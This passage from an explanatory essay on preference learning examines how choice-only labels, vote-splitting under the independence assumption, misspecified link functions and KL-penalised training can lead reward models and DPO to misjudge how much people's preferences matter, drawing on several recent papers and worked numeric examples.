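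Labels that record only which response a person prefers don't show how much that preference matters, which is a problem when training improves responses to some prompts at the expense of others. In one run of direct preference optimisation, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test prompts and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell. They prove that no method that uses only choices can always find the best available model. For example, if one model is better on a medical question and another is better on a question of style, people who agree about which response is better on each question would give identical labels, even if they disagreed about which question matters more.

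They therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The annotators gave more than 25,000 such answers and reported that this took 6% to 10% longer per item than choosing alone. The researchers then trained models to match the stated amounts. They tested the idea in three ways:

- Annotators compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, it was right 92% of the time and choices were right 33% of the time.
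- With another reward model standing in for people, training on the size of each difference achieved about 50% more reward than training on its direction.
- With real labels and ordinary chatbot training, both methods favoured the preferred response only about 51% of the time. When each case counted in proportion to the stated amount, the figures were 57% for amounts and 53% for choices. Training on choices did better on matters of style, with 67% against 56%.

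The evidence is strongest in the simplest setting. Both models scored barely above chance on the real data, which suggests that neither had learned much from it.

Whitfill and Slocum aim to serve one developer's preferences and leave aside how to combine different people's. If people in the painkiller example stated amounts of money in proportion to their utility, those amounts would favour Y. But money is a poor measure of welfare across people with different incomes. A student who needs the Pell Grant might offer less for information about it than a wealthy student would offer to avoid reading it. Dividing each person's amounts by the spread of those amounts, as Whitfill and Slocum do, reduces this problem but hides any real difference in how much people have at stake overall. Stated amounts also depend on what people notice, so an annotator who misses the dangerous medical advice would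 pay nothing to correct it.

### Similar responses that split the vote

The logit model also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is on offer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of a chatbot guessing someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of the choices. If the list also includes "feline", the model predicts a third for each. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline".

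Xu and colleagues find that standard reward modelling and direct preference optimisation fail in this way only when annotators choose among three or more responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and annotators choose among two responses of the first kind and one of the second. The choices split 30%, 30% and 40%, so the less popular kind scores log(40/30), or 0.29, higher. If annotators had instead compared one response of each kind, the more popular kind would have scored log(60/40), or 0.41, higher.

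The incentive is perverse because when a starting policy already produces mostly popular responses, more of them appear on each list and split the votes. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They used GPT-4 as the annotator and told it to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. The annotator chose GPT-4's longer answers about 70% of the time, whether it saw one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. A reward model fitted to the pairs correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher, but one fitted to the lists of four scored GPT-3.5's higher.

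Some less common training methods fail even with pairwise comparisons, because they use the probability of each exact wording as its score. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer an idea that takes ten words to express and 40% prefer one that takes a thousand. The longer idea can be worded in many more ways. If it has 100 wordings and the popular idea has 10, matching the 60 to 40 split for every pair of wordings gives the popular idea only 13% of the total probability. Standard RLHF avoids this because it gives equivalent wordings equal scores, so training doesn't change their relative probabilities.

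### The curve between scores and choices

The link function, the curve that turns a score gap into a choice probability, need not be logistic. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, simulated people whose choices followed other curves. On one of these curves, a reward gap of 1 produces a 56% majority and a gap of 2 produces a 94% majority. Fitting a logistic curve to these majorities would give gaps of 0.24 and 2.8, which would make the second gap seem more than eleven times as large as the first when it is only twice as large.

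Kallus proposes learning the policy without assuming a particular curve. This is possible because the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B by the same majority as B beats C, the two gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. With enough varied comparisons, these relationships determine the scores up to one overall scale and a constant for each prompt. The scale and constants don't affect which policy is best once the developer has fixed how far the policy may move from the starting one.

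Kallus trained policies on 1,000 simulated preferences and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. All the methods performed well when the curve was logistic. Direct preference optimisation got worse as the curve departed further from that shape. A method that estimated the curve together with the policy was less affected, although its objective is hard to optimise, which caused other problems.

This removes one assumption of the Bradley–Terry model but keeps another, that every comparison follows the same curve. In the painkiller example, a 62% majority prefers X even though Y's average utility is higher by 1. If people agreed about another pair with the same average gap, most would prefer the response with the higher average utility. No single increasing curve can fit both pairs.

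### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that only the order of scores matters, which resolves the objections about spacing for a system that picks the best of several finished responses. They suggest that even an ordinary classifier could provide the order by predicting from a single response whether it won its comparison.

But the labels must first show the true order of the responses. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators favour the truly better response at least half the time, and more often when the difference is larger. This assumption is reasonable if people share a goal and make random mistakes. It fails in the painkiller example, where 62% of choices favour the response with the lower average utility even though nobody has made a systematic mistake.

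Ranking responses correctly is also not enough when training balances reward against a KL penalty. Suppose three responses have utilities of 4, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 1%, 49% and 50%. A policy trained on the true utilities at t = 1 gives the best response 23% of the time and has an average utility of 1.48. If the reward model instead scores the responses 1.1, 1 and 0, the order is the same. But a policy trained on these scores until it has moved equally far in KL divergence gives the best response only 3% of the time and averages 1.07, because training has mostly replaced the worst response with the middle one.

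A developer weighing a gain on one prompt against a loss on another needs to know the size of each, as with the spelling error and the medical advice. The same applies to weighing a gain for some users against a loss for others. Even with a perfect record of which response each user prefers, the developer could not tell whether the 30% who take other medicines lose 8 from the shorter answer or only 2.
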